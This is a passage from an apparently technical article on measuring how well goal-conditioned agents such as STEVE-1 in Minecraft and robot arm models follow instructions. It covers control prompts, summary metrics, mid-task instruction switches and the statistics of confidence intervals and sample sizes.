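Nonsense prompts are the easiest control to set up, and robotics researchers use random sentences similarly. The words should have nothing to do with the game, because "tree a chop" would probably still make the agent chop wood. As with neutral prompts, several are safer than one, because STEVE-1's prior might lead the agent to swim for one nonsense prompt and dig for another. With ten prompts, the tester can see whether they all lower the log count or whether one or two account for the drop.

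A random goal vector avoids the text entirely. The tester draws a vector *u* with random entries and rescales it to the length of a real goal vector *z*:

*z*<sub>random</sub> = |*z*| · *u* / |*u*|.

The length matters because the network adds a multiple of this vector to its representation of each frame, so a longer vector generally changes the representation more. Even at the right length, a random vector may be much less like the network's usual inputs than any prompt is, since the vectors of real clips probably occupy only a small part of the space. It therefore gives something like a worst case for disruption. For a fairer comparison, the tester can use the vectors of clips picked at random from ordinary play, which resemble the network's usual inputs but don't specify a particular goal.

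If meaning matters, closely related goals should reduce the targeted behaviour less than unrelated ones do. For example, "break leaves" should lower the log count less than "open the inventory", because leaves grow on trees. STEVE-1's results fit this prediction fairly well. It broke wood in all ten episodes with the wood clip, four with the leaves clip, three with the dirt clip, one each with the clips for seeds and going underwater, and none with the other six. General disruption would not explain why it broke wood so much more often with the leaves clip than with most of the others. In the experiment by Baker and colleagues, the two digging prompts also both raised the amount of dirt, as related goals should.

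A further test is to ask the agent to avoid the target. *Scaling Goal-based Exploration via Pruning Proto-goals* (2023) identifies which candidate goals an agent can control by comparing the estimated value of seeking each goal with the value of avoiding it. One sanity check used a four-by-four grid world with a timer that counts from 1 to 100 whatever the agent does. The timer reaches 50 whether the agent seeks or avoids that goal, so the goal is not controllable. The measure correctly classified the goals in this check as controllable or uncontrollable.

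For a game-playing agent, the equivalent would be comparing "chop a tree" with "stay away from trees". This works only if the agent understands negative instructions, and one trained on short clips may respond to the word "trees" by chopping one. The timer is easier to adapt. Adding a column for something the agent can't affect, such as the in-game time of day at the end of a fixed-length episode, provides a check on the experiment itself. If that column differs between prompts, the starting states or episode lengths also differed.

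Rates can separate the explanations more directly than any extra prompt. The log count is a product of three things:

logs = minutes near a tree × share of those minutes spent chopping × logs per minute of chopping.

The numbers in this example are invented too:

| Prompt | Minutes near a tree | Share spent chopping | Logs per minute of chopping | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 50% | 10 | 4 |
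| "collect seeds" | 0.8 | 12.5% | 10 | 1 |
| "go swimming" | 0.2 | 50% | 10 | 1 |
| Nonsense words | 0.8 | 50% | 2.5 | 1 |

The agent collects three fewer logs under each of the three prompts. Under "collect seeds", it has trees within reach but mostly leaves them alone, which is the best evidence that the prompt overrode its habit of chopping trees. Under "go swimming", it spends less time around trees but chops as usual when it finds one. Under the nonsense prompt, it spends as long hitting trees as usual but gets far fewer logs, perhaps because it keeps looking away before the log breaks.

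Real results will be less clear-cut, and the tester has to decide what counts as being near a tree. But the game already tracks the positions of the agent and the blocks, so the extra measurements add little work compared with the runs.

### Summarising the table

A table with eleven goals and four metrics is hard to take in, so papers usually reduce it to a few numbers. Three common choices are the ratio to no goal, the standardised difference, and the rank of the intended goal in its column. The standardised difference is

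*d* = (M(*g*) − M(0)) / *s*,

where *s* is the standard deviation, the typical spread between episodes under the same prompt. Suppose *s* is 3 for logs, 4 for seeds and 20 for seconds looking up. The first invented table then gives these scores:

| Goal and its metric | Ratio to no goal | Standardised difference | Rank in its column |
|---|---|---|---|
| "chop a tree", logs | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1st of 5 |
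| "collect seeds", seeds | 4.0 | 1.5 | 1st of 5 |
| "look at the sky", seconds looking up | 18.0 | 4.3 | 1st of 5 |

The agent is more steerable towards seeds when measured by the ratio and towards logs when measured by the standardised difference, while the ranks are tied.

The ratio is easy to understand but doesn't show the size of the default. Collecting 3 blocks of dirt instead of 0.1 gives a ratio of 30, and if the unconditional agent never dug, the ratio would be infinite. Ratios can also make a fall look larger than a rise when the plain counts show the opposite. In the example, "chop a tree" multiplies the log count by 2.5, a gain of six logs, while "collect seeds" divides it by 4, a loss of only three.

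The standardised difference depends on the test worlds as well as the agent. If half the episodes start in a forest and half on a bare plain, log counts will vary a lot and *s* will be large. Starting every episode in similar woodland might halve *s* and double the score, with the same agent and the same average gain. Standardised differences are therefore hard to compare between papers that use different starting states.

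Ranks are harder to distort in these ways, but they don't show the size of the effect. "Chop a tree" would still come first if it produced 4.1 logs instead of 10. *STEVE-1* uses ranks for its MineCLIP scores, and nine of its eleven goals came first. If the clips had no effect, only about one would come first by luck, so this is strong evidence that content matters. The other two goals came second because the agent confused digging with getting dirt, and swimming with going underwater. A rank therefore also depends on how many closely related goals the test includes.

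All nine of these scores would be the same if the nonsense prompt had left the log count at 4, so they don't show the problem with that prompt. A paper that makes claims about unrelated goals should therefore publish the whole table.

Mutual information takes a different approach, by measuring how much an agent's behaviour depends on its goal without specifying what the agent should do. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *ReSteer*, apply it to robots that follow written instructions. For a robot in state *S* with instruction *L*, they measure how much the instruction reduces the uncertainty about the next action *A*:

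*I*(*A*; *L* | *S*) = *H*(*A* | *S*) − *H*(*A* | *S*, *L*).

This has the same form as the limit on training data described earlier, but applies to the trained policy. In the guidance example, the agent at λ = 0 hits the tree 30% of the time under "chop a tree" and 15% under "collect seeds". If the two goals are equally common, the mutual information between the goal and whether the agent hits the tree is about 0.02 bits out of a possible 1. At λ = 6, the rates are 92% and 2%, and the mutual information is about 0.73 bits.

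Mutual information ignores the direction of an effect. An agent that hit the tree 2% of the time under "chop a tree" and 92% under "collect seeds" would also score 0.73 bits, despite doing the opposite of what its user wanted. Disruption also raises the score, because an agent that spins on the spot under one prompt and plays normally under another is still responding to its prompt. High mutual information is therefore necessary but not sufficient for strong steering.

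However, Chen and colleagues found that this measure correlated strongly with how often robots completed a new task after the instruction changed partway through an old one. Their robots already knew the tasks. The three models they tested each succeeded more than 90% of the time on single tasks, but averaged only 25%, 30% and 40% when the instruction changed mid-task. When a robot has the skills and fails mainly by carrying on with the old task, a stronger response to the instruction is likely to move it towards the new task.

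Mutual information also takes much less work to measure, because it requires only the policy's action probabilities in the states of interest. Testing every switch between ten tasks, with ten attempts at each, takes 900 runs for just one switching point per task. Chen and colleagues use mutual information to find the states where the instruction has the least influence on a robot's actions, then generate extra training data starting from those states.

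## Does behaviour change when only the instruction changes?

The STEVE-1 test used the same ten worlds for every prompt, and robotics researchers have since made this kind of test stricter. They place several objects within a robot arm's reach, change only the instruction, and record which object the arm goes for. Some also change the instruction while the arm is moving. Results from tabletop arms are weak evidence about how steerable any game-playing agent is, but they show what the design can detect, and a tester can use the same design in a game.

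### Asking for a different object

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, tested four robot models that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. In ten simulated scenes with groceries and a basket, all four succeeded at least 98% of the time with the usual instructions, such as "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket". The researchers then replaced "ketchup" with "milk" or another item within reach, and left everything else the same.

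| Model | Went for the requested item | Went for the original item |
|---|---|---|
| π<sub>0.5</sub> | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| FastWAM | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 96.3% |

Each scene has six items, so an arm that chose at random would go for the requested item about 17% of the time, and all four models did worse. In trials with a real robot, two of the models went for the original item 81% and 94% of the time.

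In *InstructMove*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) got nearly the opposite result with π<sub>0.5</sub>. They fine-tuned it on scenes where several objects were plausible targets and only the instruction identified the right one. They then ran each of 100 new scenes under five instructions, keeping the scene the same. "Reached" means the gripper came within a set distance of an object.

| Instruction | Reached the named object | Lifted the named object | Reached any object | Lifted any object |
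|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual target | 74% | 48% | – | – |
| Another object in the scene | 72% | 53% | – | – |
| Just "object" | – | – | 100% | 66% |
| Empty | – | – | 100% | 64% |
| An object that is not there | – | – | 99% | 66% |

The robot found the second object about as often as the first, so the instruction clearly influenced its choice. The training data most likely explains why this result differs from that of Jiang and colleagues. Lian and colleagues found that robot datasets often make the instruction redundant. Zhao and colleagues used scenes that made it necessary.

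The two studies also counted different things. Jiang and colleagues required a committed approach, whereas *InstructMove* counted coming close to an object, which a gripper wandering across the table could do with several objects. To rule out wandering, we would need to know how often the gripper reached the second object when the instruction named the first, which *InstructMove* doesn't report.

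The last three rows cover instructions that don't identify an object in the scene. If the instruction only mentions an "object", lifting any object is a reasonable response. With an empty instruction, lifting something is the model's default behaviour. When the named object is missing, the robot should leave the others alone, but it still lifted one in 66% of scenes. The instruction therefore affected which object the robot grasped but had little influence on whether it grasped one. The fine-tuning tasks all involved picking something up, so they did little to teach the robot when not to.

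The difference between 66% and 48% doesn't show that the robot grasps better without a valid target, because any object counts towards the 66%. The runs without a valid target also lasted for the full time limit, while a run with a named target could end as soon as the robot lifted it.

### Sensitivity is not obedience

Jiang and colleagues also measured how much a new instruction changed the movements that the models predicted. They kept the camera image the same, extracted a predicted movement from each layer of the network, and computed its mean squared difference from the prediction under the original instruction. They compared three kinds of replacement:

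- a noun for something outside the scene
- the name of another object in the scene
- a random sentence, along the lines of "The purple whale is resting next to the volcano"

The random sentences generally changed the predictions most, even though they were meaningless as instructions, and the nouns from outside the scene changed them least. This may be partly because a random sentence replaces every word, while the other two changes replace only a noun.

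Like mutual information, a squared difference has no direction, so it can't show whether the arm turned towards the requested object. Suppose the ketchup is to the right of the gripper and the milk is straight ahead. Write each movement as two numbers, for distance right and distance forward. The original movement is *a*<sub>0</sub> = (1, 0), and a perfectly obedient movement towards the milk would be *a*\* = (0, 1). For a predicted movement *a*, one measure of obedience is how far it has shifted from the first towards the second:

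obedience = (*a* − *a*<sub>0</sub>) · (*a*\* − *a*<sub>0</sub>) / |*a*\* − *a*<sub>0</sub>|<sup>2</sup>.

This is 0 for the original movement and 1 for the obedient one. With invented predictions:

| Instruction | Predicted movement | Mean squared change | Obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| "pick up the ketchup" | (1, 0) | 0 | 0% |
| "pick up the milk" | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.01 | 10% |
| Random sentence | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.25 | 0% |

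The random sentence changes the arm's movement 25 times as much as the request for milk does, but brings the arm no closer to carrying out that request.

Success rates can mislead in the same way. If success drops when the instruction is replaced, the model is sensitive to the wording, but it may still not follow the instruction. In the grocery scenes, replacing the instruction with random sentences cut π<sub>0.5</sub>'s success at the original task from 98% to 65%. But when the instruction named a different item, the model went for that item only 13% of the time.

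Jiang and colleagues checked whether the network had lost the new target. A simple classifier could identify the requested item from the network's internal values with almost perfect accuracy. This is less surprising than it sounds, because the classifier used the values at the positions of the instruction's own words. Still, it shows that the network contained the information and that the failure came later, in how the network used it.

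### Changing the instruction partway through

A robot that picks the right object at the start may still be unable to change course. Chen and colleagues tested this with ten tasks that share one simulated scene, including opening a drawer, turning on a stove and moving a bowl. They started the robot on one task, replaced the instruction at step *t*, and recorded whether the robot completed the new task. Their steerability score is the average success rate over all the switches:

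score = average over *i*, *t* and *j* ≠ *i* of *P*(completes *j* | state at step *t* of task *i*, instruction *j*).

They switched every five steps up to step 100 and ran each combination ten times, for about 18,000 runs. The averages mentioned earlier are for OpenVLA-OFT (25.2%), MolmoACT (29.5%) and π<sub>0.5</sub> (40.3%), all of which exceeded 90% on single tasks. They also define a coverage ratio, the share of usable states from which the robot can switch between two tasks in both directions.

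They separate the directions because a switch may work one way and fail the other. In their tests with a real robot, a fine-tuned π<sub>0.5</sub> succeeded in every trial when its only task was to close an oven or to put a bowl on a shelf. When they interrupted it before it had grasped anything, it switched from the bowl to the oven 40% of the time, but never from the oven to the bowl.

A low score could mean that the robot ignored the new instruction or that it couldn't carry it out from the situation it was in. Chen and colleagues favour the first explanation because their models are good at every task. But this only shows that the models can handle the situations that normally occur during each task. A robot that already holds a bowl has to put it down before it can pick up a bottle, and it may never have seen anyone do that. Recording whether the robot at least moves towards the new target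 would help separate the two explanations.

The score also depends on when the switches happen. *DERAIL* (2026) gives success rates at four switching points in the same ten-task scene:

| Model | Step 10 | Step 15 | Step 20 | Step 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 41% | 22% | 12% | 12% |
| π<sub>0.5</sub> | 90% | 73% | 52% | 34% |
| LingBot-VA | 94% | 82% | 68% | 59% |

By step 60, π<sub>0.5</sub> was down to 18%. A tester who switched only at step 10 would conclude that it handles interruptions well.

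### What holds a robot to its first course

*DERAIL* calls this failure "trajectory hijacking". The robot completes or drifts towards a task that is no longer requested, usually because the current scene resembles the middle of that task. The researchers deleted the robot's queued movements and cleared its short-term memory at each switch, so neither can explain the result.

Their explanation, like the earlier one for agents that ignore their goals, is that the model learns to continue whatever the scene suggests. In human demonstrations, a gripper close to a bowl nearly always goes on to grasp it.

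The best evidence comes from the instruction "remain still". One study fine-tuned a model on this instruction, then switched to it while the robot was working. The robot often kept moving, especially when the gripper was already near an object. Inability is a poor explanation, because the robot only had to stop.

An experiment by Chen and colleagues helps explain why later switches are harder. They trained a classifier to tell which of two instructions a robot was following from the network's visual representation. The classifier was unreliable while the robot was still approaching, when the two runs looked nearly the same, but almost perfect once the robot had touched or moved an object. As the scene reveals more of the old task, the network can rely less on the instruction.

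*DERAIL* also tests a correction that works much like classifier-free guidance. In its simplest form, the program asks the model for a movement under the new instruction and another under the old one, then exaggerates the difference:

movement = *a*<sub>new</sub> + *w*(*a*<sub>new</sub> − *a*<sub>old</sub>).

This method compares the new goal with the old one, whereas the guidance used with STEVE-1 compares a goal with no goal. With *w* = 0.6, it raised the success rate of an earlier model, π<sub>0</sub>, from 6.7% to 35.4% on a set of goal switches involving block lifting and button pressing. A fuller version, which also steers away from other tasks whose demonstrations passed near the gripper's position, raised π<sub>0.5</sub> from 5.8% to 54.6% on the same set.

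This partly answers the question about skill. With the correction, π<sub>0.5</sub> finished the new task in more than half of the cases without further training. It was therefore already capable of the task in most cases, but had responded too weakly to the new instruction. Reversing the correction made results worse, so not just any disturbance to the robot would have helped.

### Multiplying quality by obedience

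Gao and colleagues' steering score for models of humanoid movement starts from basic quality, which depends on how far the movements differ statistically from reference movements and how poorly they match the request.

quality = 1000 × exp(−0.3 × first error − 1.6 × second error).

They then multiply the quality by a number between 0 and 1 for each level of added requirements. The first level includes completing a partly specified movement. The second adds a constraint, such as moving faster or keeping the arms still. The third strings together instructions from text, audio and video.

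Take the model GEM with text instructions. Its errors are 0.387 and 1.284, so its quality is 1000 × exp(−2.17), or about 114. Its published scores are 68.4 at the first level and 16.1 at the second. Dividing each score by the one before gives the share of each requirement that it fulfilled:

114.1 × 0.60 = 68.4, and 68.4 × 0.24 = 16.1.

The published third-level score is 42.1, but this formula multiplies 16.1 by another factor of at most 1, so it cannot give a score above 16.1. Every model with a third-level score has the same inconsistency, so those scores must come from a different calculation.

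Multiplication favours models that do reasonably well at everything. With an average, a model that moved perfectly and ignored every constraint could still get half marks. With a product it gets zero. The drawback, as with other summary scores, is that the product conceals where a model fell short:

| Model, with text instructions | Basic quality | First-level factor | Second-level factor | Second-level score |
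|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | 114.1 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 16.1 |
| MotionCraft | 114.9 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 22.7 |
| TextOp | 82.7 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 20.4 |

MotionCraft has the highest second-level score of the six text models, but TextOp, which has the lowest basic quality, met the added constraints best. Anyone choosing a model for how well it follows instructions would want to see the factors behind the score.

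Gao and colleagues also note that steering scores are consistently lower than quality scores, and take this as evidence that generating a movement and steering it are separate abilities. But much of that gap is inevitable, because the calculation multiplies by a number below 1, which always lowers the score. TextOp's results are better evidence for their view.

The factors have no unprompted baseline either. A model passes a "faster" test if its movement is shorter than the reference movement, and a "slower" test if it is longer. A model that always produces short movements would pass the "faster" tests and fail the "slower" ones without responding to either request. Comparing the same model's movement with and without the constraint would show whether the constraint changed anything.

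### Running the test in a game

Games are well suited to this design because a program can often save the whole situation and restore it exactly. For Minecraft, a saved state should include the landscape, the animals, the agent's position and inventory, the game's random number generator, and the agent's memory of earlier frames. To check the save, the tester can restore it twice with the same goal and the same random numbers for the agent. The two runs should be identical.

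The simplest version tests goals from a standing start. The tester saves a state with a tree, grass and bare dirt all a few steps away, then runs copies of it under "chop a tree", "collect seeds", "get dirt", a nonsense prompt and no goal. Each copy needs several runs, since the agent draws its actions at random. For each saved state *s*, the effect of asking for wood instead of seeds is

difference(*s*) = mean logs from *s* under "chop a tree" − mean logs from *s* under "collect seeds".

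The tester should record what the agent goes for first as well as how much it collects, because an agent may respond to the prompt but lack the skill to collect much. A prompt for something absent, such as "hunt a sheep" where there are no sheep, would show whether the agent falls back on chopping wood.

The second version changes the goal midway, as SIMA's testers did with their interrupted instructions. *DERAIL* offers two ways to do this. In one, each robot works on the first task until the switch. This is realistic, but some robots may have got further than others by then. In the other, every robot starts from the same saved state partway through a task, which makes the comparison fairer. This method also includes control runs in which the instruction stays the same.

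A game can combine the two. The tester runs the agent under "collect seeds" for 1,500 frames, saves the state with the agent's memory, and continues from there in four ways. These results for the next 1,500 frames are invented:

| Goal after the save | Agent's memory | Logs collected after the save |
|---|---|---|
| "collect seeds" | Kept | 0.5 |
| None | Kept | 1.5 |
| "chop a tree" | Kept | 2 |
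| "chop a tree" | Cleared | 5 |

Switching to "chop a tree" adds 1.5 logs compared with keeping the old goal. But removing the old goal adds 1 log, so the new goal accounts for only 0.5. Clearing the memory adds another 3 logs, which suggests that the agent's recent seed-collecting was reducing the number of logs it collected. Clearing the memory doesn't create an unfamiliar condition, because the agent starts every episode with an empty memory. If clearing it had made no difference, the tester would look for the cause in the scene, such as a lack of nearby trees or a view that resembles seed-collecting.

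The tester should switch the instruction at several points and in both directions, because a single early switch would have made π<sub>0.5</sub> look far more steerable than it was. Switching at fixed intervals, such as every 500 frames, prevents anyone from choosing convenient moments. The tester should also add some switches at awkward moments, such as changing the instruction to "collect seeds" after 30 of the 60 frames needed to cut a log, to test whether the agent can abandon a half-cut trunk. Finishing that log would take only another second and a half, and a person might do the same, but an agent that then cuts down the rest of the tree is ignoring the new goal.

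## How many runs are needed, and what do the confidence intervals cover?

All of these tests need repeated runs, because an agent may collect nine blocks of dirt in one episode and three in the next under the same prompt. Testers usually average the episodes and report a 95% confidence interval. If the experiment were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way should contain the true average. The interval covers only the kinds of variation the tester sampled, so if every episode used the same trained agent, it doesn't show how a newly trained one would behave.

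### Sources of variation

| What varies | Example | How to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| The world | Some starting points have trees nearby | Use many environment seeds |
| The agent's random choices | It draws each action from a set of probabilities | Run more episodes |
| The wording of the prompt | "get dirt" or "dig as far as possible" | Use several wordings of each goal |
| The training run | A new training seed gives a different network | Train several agents |

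Before a text-prompted episode begins, STEVE-1's prior also picks a goal vector at random from those that fit the prompt, so the same words can produce slightly different goals.

For each prompt, Lifshitz and colleagues ran one trained agent once in each of ten worlds. Their confidence intervals therefore cover variation from the worlds and the agent's random choices, but not from rewording the prompt or retraining the agent.

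New worlds are worth more than repeats in old ones. Let σ<sub>W</sub> be the standard deviation between worlds and σ<sub>A</sub> the standard deviation between repeats in the same world. With *W* worlds and *R* episodes in each, the standard error, which is the typical error of the average, is

SE = √(σ<sub>W</sub><sup>2</sup>/*W* + σ<sub>A</sub><sup>2</sup>/(*WR*)).

If σ<sub>W</sub> is 4 blocks and σ<sub>A</sub> is 3, one episode in each of 110 worlds gives a standard error of 0.48 blocks, while eleven episodes in each of ten worlds give 1.30. This may matter for STEVE-1's baseline of 110 unconditional episodes, since the paper does not state how many different worlds those episodes used. If all 110 came from the ten worlds used for the prompted runs, an interval that treated the episodes as independent would be far too narrow at these values.

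### One agent or a training method

In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Patterson, Neumann and colleagues compare a trained agent to one laboratory rat and a training method to the rat's subspecies. Sending one rat through a maze a thousand times gives a precise average for that rat, but very little information about others of its subspecies.

Training runs with identical settings can produce very different results. In an experiment from *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), researchers trained a simulated runner ten times, changing only the random seed, and split the results into two groups of five. A standard test wrongly found a significant difference between the groups (*p* = 0.0016). The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two groups really have the same average. In *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), Colas, Sigaud and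 Oudeyer found a similar false difference between two sets of runs of another algorithm (*p* = 0.031).

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games. They then drew small samples from these runs to see what a typical paper, with three to ten runs, would have reported. The median scores varied so much that a reliable comparison needed 50 to 100 runs.

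All of this evidence comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent generates its own training data and an unlucky start can harm the rest of training. STEVE-1 learned from fixed recordings, and such training is usually more stable. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) found that the middle 90% of their supervised training runs spanned at most 5% of the possible range, much less than in most of their reinforcement learning experiments. But those supervised runs trained image classifiers. A game-playing agent makes thousands of choices in a row, so small differences between two networks can add up, and classifier-free guidance may amplify them. Measuring how much STEVE-1 would vary would require training it again.

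Training five copies of STEVE-1 would have cost about $300, based on the $60 that Lifshitz and colleagues report for one. All five would start from the same VPT weights, so the results would cover variation from the goal training but not from the much more expensive training of VPT.

Suppose the standard deviation is 2 blocks between trained agents and 5 between episodes, with each episode in a new world:

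| Design | Total episodes | Standard error for the training method |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, 1,000 episodes | 1,000 | 2.0 |
| Five agents, ten episodes each | 50 | 1.1 |

The 1,000 episodes would give a standard error of only 0.16 for that one agent. Using this figure for the method would leave out nearly all of the uncertainty. For a claim about the method, the tester should average each agent's episodes, then calculate the interval from the five averages. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same point about a test whose result was correct for two runs but could not establish that the methods behind them differed.

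Few papers on game-playing agents measure how results vary across training runs. Most of their confidence intervals, including those for the 1,000 episodes per prompt in the VPT experiment, are computed from episodes played by one trained network. Such intervals can support a claim that a particular released agent is steerable, but not that one training method produces more steerable agents than another.

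### Recovering the spread from "get dirt"

Under "get dirt", STEVE-1 collected an average of 9.2 blocks, with a 95% interval from 5.7 to 12.7. The usual formula for such an interval is

average ± *c* · *s*/√*n*,

where *s* is the standard deviation between episodes, *n* is the number of episodes, and *s*/√*n* is the standard error. The multiplier *c* is 1.96 for large samples. With ten episodes it should be 2.262, because ten episodes give only a rough estimate of *s*. The dirt table specifies neither the multiplier nor the number of episodes, but the paper's appendix gives ten per prompt. The interval extends 3.5 blocks either side of the average, so:

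| Multiplier | Standard error | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.96 | 3.5/1.96 = 1.79 | 1.79 × √10 = 5.6 |
| 2.262 | 3.5/2.262 = 1.55 | 1.55 × √10 = 4.9 |

The standard deviation is therefore about 5 blocks. The interval from 5.7 to 12.7 blocks describes only the uncertainty about the average, not the spread of individual episodes. If the episodes follow a bell curve with that standard deviation, about a third of them would produce fewer than 4 blocks or more than 14.

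The spread may not be bell-shaped either. Tanaka and Mahmood trained two algorithms 100 times on each of 59 tasks, and a standard test found evidence against a bell shape in about 68% of the results. In one task, about 30% of the runs failed completely, and these runs fell outside one standard deviation of the average. With ten episodes, plotting all ten counts shows the spread most clearly.

### Seven blocks of dirt

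Under the prompt "break a flower", the average was 0.7 blocks of dirt and the interval was −0.2 to 1.6. The interval includes negative amounts, which are impossible, because the formula assumes that the average is equally likely to be too high or too low by any given amount. This is a poor approximation when most of the counts are zero.

The published figures nearly reveal the original counts. Ten whole numbers with an average of 0.7 must add up to seven. With the usual definition of the standard deviation, only three sets of counts produce the published interval:

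| Blocks in the ten episodes | Multiplier used | Bootstrap interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 1, 1 and six zeros | 2.262 | 0.1 to 1.5 |
| 3, 3, 1 and seven zeros | 2.262 | 0 to 1.5 |
| 4, 3 and eight zeros | 1.96 | 0 to 1.7 |

So at least six of the ten episodes produced no dirt at all, and one or two episodes supplied most of the total.

The last column shows the interval the bootstrap would have given. This method draws ten counts at random from the ten observed ones, allowing repeats, and records their average. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of those averages form the interval. The interval cannot go below zero because no count is negative.

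But the bootstrap treats the ten episodes as if they included every kind of episode that could happen. In an example from Patterson and colleagues, about 5% of training runs fail badly. A sample of ten contains no failures about 60% of the time, and resampling can't add one. If one world in twenty started the agent in a pit it had to dig out of, a sample of ten worlds would probably not include one. In 2018, Colas and colleagues advised against bootstrap tests with fewer than 20 runs. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, raised the minimum to 50 after finding too many false positives in smaller samples.

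Another option is a count model, the simplest of which is the Poisson model, where each block is collected independently of the others at a steady rate. It gives an interval of 0.3 to 1.4 for the flower prompt, which looks sensible. But a Poisson count has a variance (the square of the standard deviation) equal to its average. Under "get dirt" the variance is 24 to 32, about three times the average of 9.2, probably because an agent that digs up one block tends to dig up the next. The Poisson interval for "get dirt", 7.4 to 11.3, is therefore much too narrow.

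The negative binomial model allows for such bursts with an extra number *k*:

variance = average + average<sup>2</sup>/*k*.

A smaller *k* means more bursts. This model fits the data better, but ten episodes are too few to estimate *k* well. For the flower prompt, a simple estimate of *k* ranges from 0.3 to 0.6, depending on which of the three sets of counts is correct.

*Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* (2025) cites a 1956 theorem that essentially rules out exact confidence intervals for an average without assumptions about the shape of the data. For ten episodes, it is reasonable to publish the counts, use the 2.262 multiplier when few of them are zero, and treat any interval for a count like the flower prompt's as rough.

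Success rates have a better solution. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) notes that the usual formula for a proportion can also go below zero when the sample is small and the true rate is low. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) tested several methods on small evaluations of language models and found that Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals remained accurate. For a success rate *p* in *n* episodes, the Wilson interval is

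[*p* + *z*<sup>2</sup>/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*<sup>2</sup>/(4*n*<sup>2</sup>))] / (1 + *z*<sup>2</sup>/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

For STEVE-1's results with clips, this gives:

| Result | Usual formula | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Broke a flower in 2 of 10 episodes | −5% to 45% | 6% to 51% |
| Dug in 10 of 10 episodes | 100% to 100% | 72% to 100% |

### Overlapping intervals

STEVE-1 averaged 2.7 blocks of dirt under "collect seeds", with an interval of 0.9 to 4.5. This overlaps with the flower prompt's interval of −0.2 to 1.6, but the overlap does not show that the two prompts do not differ.

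The two intervals extend 1.8 and 0.9 from their averages, so they overlap unless the averages differ by more than 1.8 + 0.9 = 2.7. But both averages are unlikely to be wrong by that much in opposite directions at once. The right threshold is closer to √(1.8<sup>2</sup> + 0.9<sup>2</sup>) = 2.01, and the observed difference of 2.0 is just below it.

A test divides the difference by its standard error, which combines the two separate ones:

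*t* = (2.7 − 0.7) / √(SE<sub>seeds</sub><sup>2</sup> + SE<sub>flower</sub><sup>2</sup>).

If Lifshitz and colleagues used the 2.262 multiplier, the standard errors are 0.80 and 0.40 and *t* is about 2.2. If they used 1.96, the standard errors are 0.92 and 0.46 and *t* is 1.95. In their 2019 guide, Colas and colleagues recommend Welch's *t*-test, which allows the two groups to have different spreads. Here, *t* must be about 2.16 for significance at the 5% level, so the result is just significant with the 2.262 multiplier (*p* about 0.04) and just short of significance with 1.96 (*p* about 0.07).

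Treating these two cases as opposite findings would be a mistake, which is why Agarwal and colleagues recommend avoiding significance tests. When two intervals overlap, they recommend calculating an interval for the difference. Here that interval runs from about 0.1 to 3.9 blocks in the first case and from −0.2 to 4.2 in the second. "Collect seeds" probably produces more dirt than "break a flower", but the difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to about four blocks.

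### Comparing prompts in the same worlds

This calculation treats the two sets of episodes as unrelated, but STEVE-1's prompts shared the same ten worlds. A tester can use this by subtracting one count from the other within each world, then averaging the ten differences. If both prompts have standard deviation σ and their counts have correlation ρ across worlds, the variance of each difference is

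2σ<sup>2</sup>(1 − ρ).

With ρ = 0.5, the variance of the difference between prompts is half what it would be in unrelated worlds, so running both prompts in ten shared worlds gives the same precision as running each prompt in twenty separate ones. A negative correlation makes the comparison less precise. This could happen if, for example, a forest raised one prompt's count and lowered the other's.

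*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) reports the same pattern in a simulated economy, where pairing helped when outcomes under the same seed were positively correlated but not when the correlation was weak. In Minecraft, the correlation comes mainly from the landscape. Two agents that start in the same place soon take different actions and see different things, so their episodes will not match closely even if they share an environment seed.

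Lifshitz and colleagues published an interval for each prompt but not the differences within worlds, so readers cannot recover ρ. Its value could easily determine whether the borderline comparison, "collect seeds" against "break a flower", is significant. With ρ = 0.5 and the 2.262 multiplier, *t* would rise from 2.2 to 2.9. With ρ = 0, *t* would stay at 2.2 and just miss significance, because a paired test with ten worlds requires 2.26 instead of 2.16.

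Pairing also allows a permutation test, like the one Abi Raad and colleagues ran on SIMA, which does not assume a bell-shaped distribution. With paired runs, the tester swaps the two prompts' labels within each world instead of shuffling all the scores. Ten worlds give 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 ways to swap or keep the labels, so the smallest possible *p*-value, counting differences in either direction, is 2/1,024, or about 0.002.

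Comparing training runs usually requires an unpaired test. Colas and colleagues treat runs of two different algorithms as unpaired, because giving both the same seed does not make their training alike.

### How many episodes

Power is the probability that a test detects a difference that really exists. Researchers often aim for 80%. With *n* episodes per goal and a standard deviation of σ, the smallest difference that a test at the 5% level will detect with 80% power is approximately

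(1.96 + 0.84) · σ · √(2/*n*).

For shared worlds, multiply this by √(1 − ρ). With σ = 5, as for "get dirt":

| Episodes per goal | Separate worlds | Shared worlds, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.3 items | 4.4 items |
| 30 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

STEVE-1 could reliably detect a difference of about six blocks with its ten episodes, while VPT could detect one of about 0.6 blocks with its 1,000, assuming the same spread. The ten-episode figures are slightly too low because the formula ignores the larger multiplier that small samples need.

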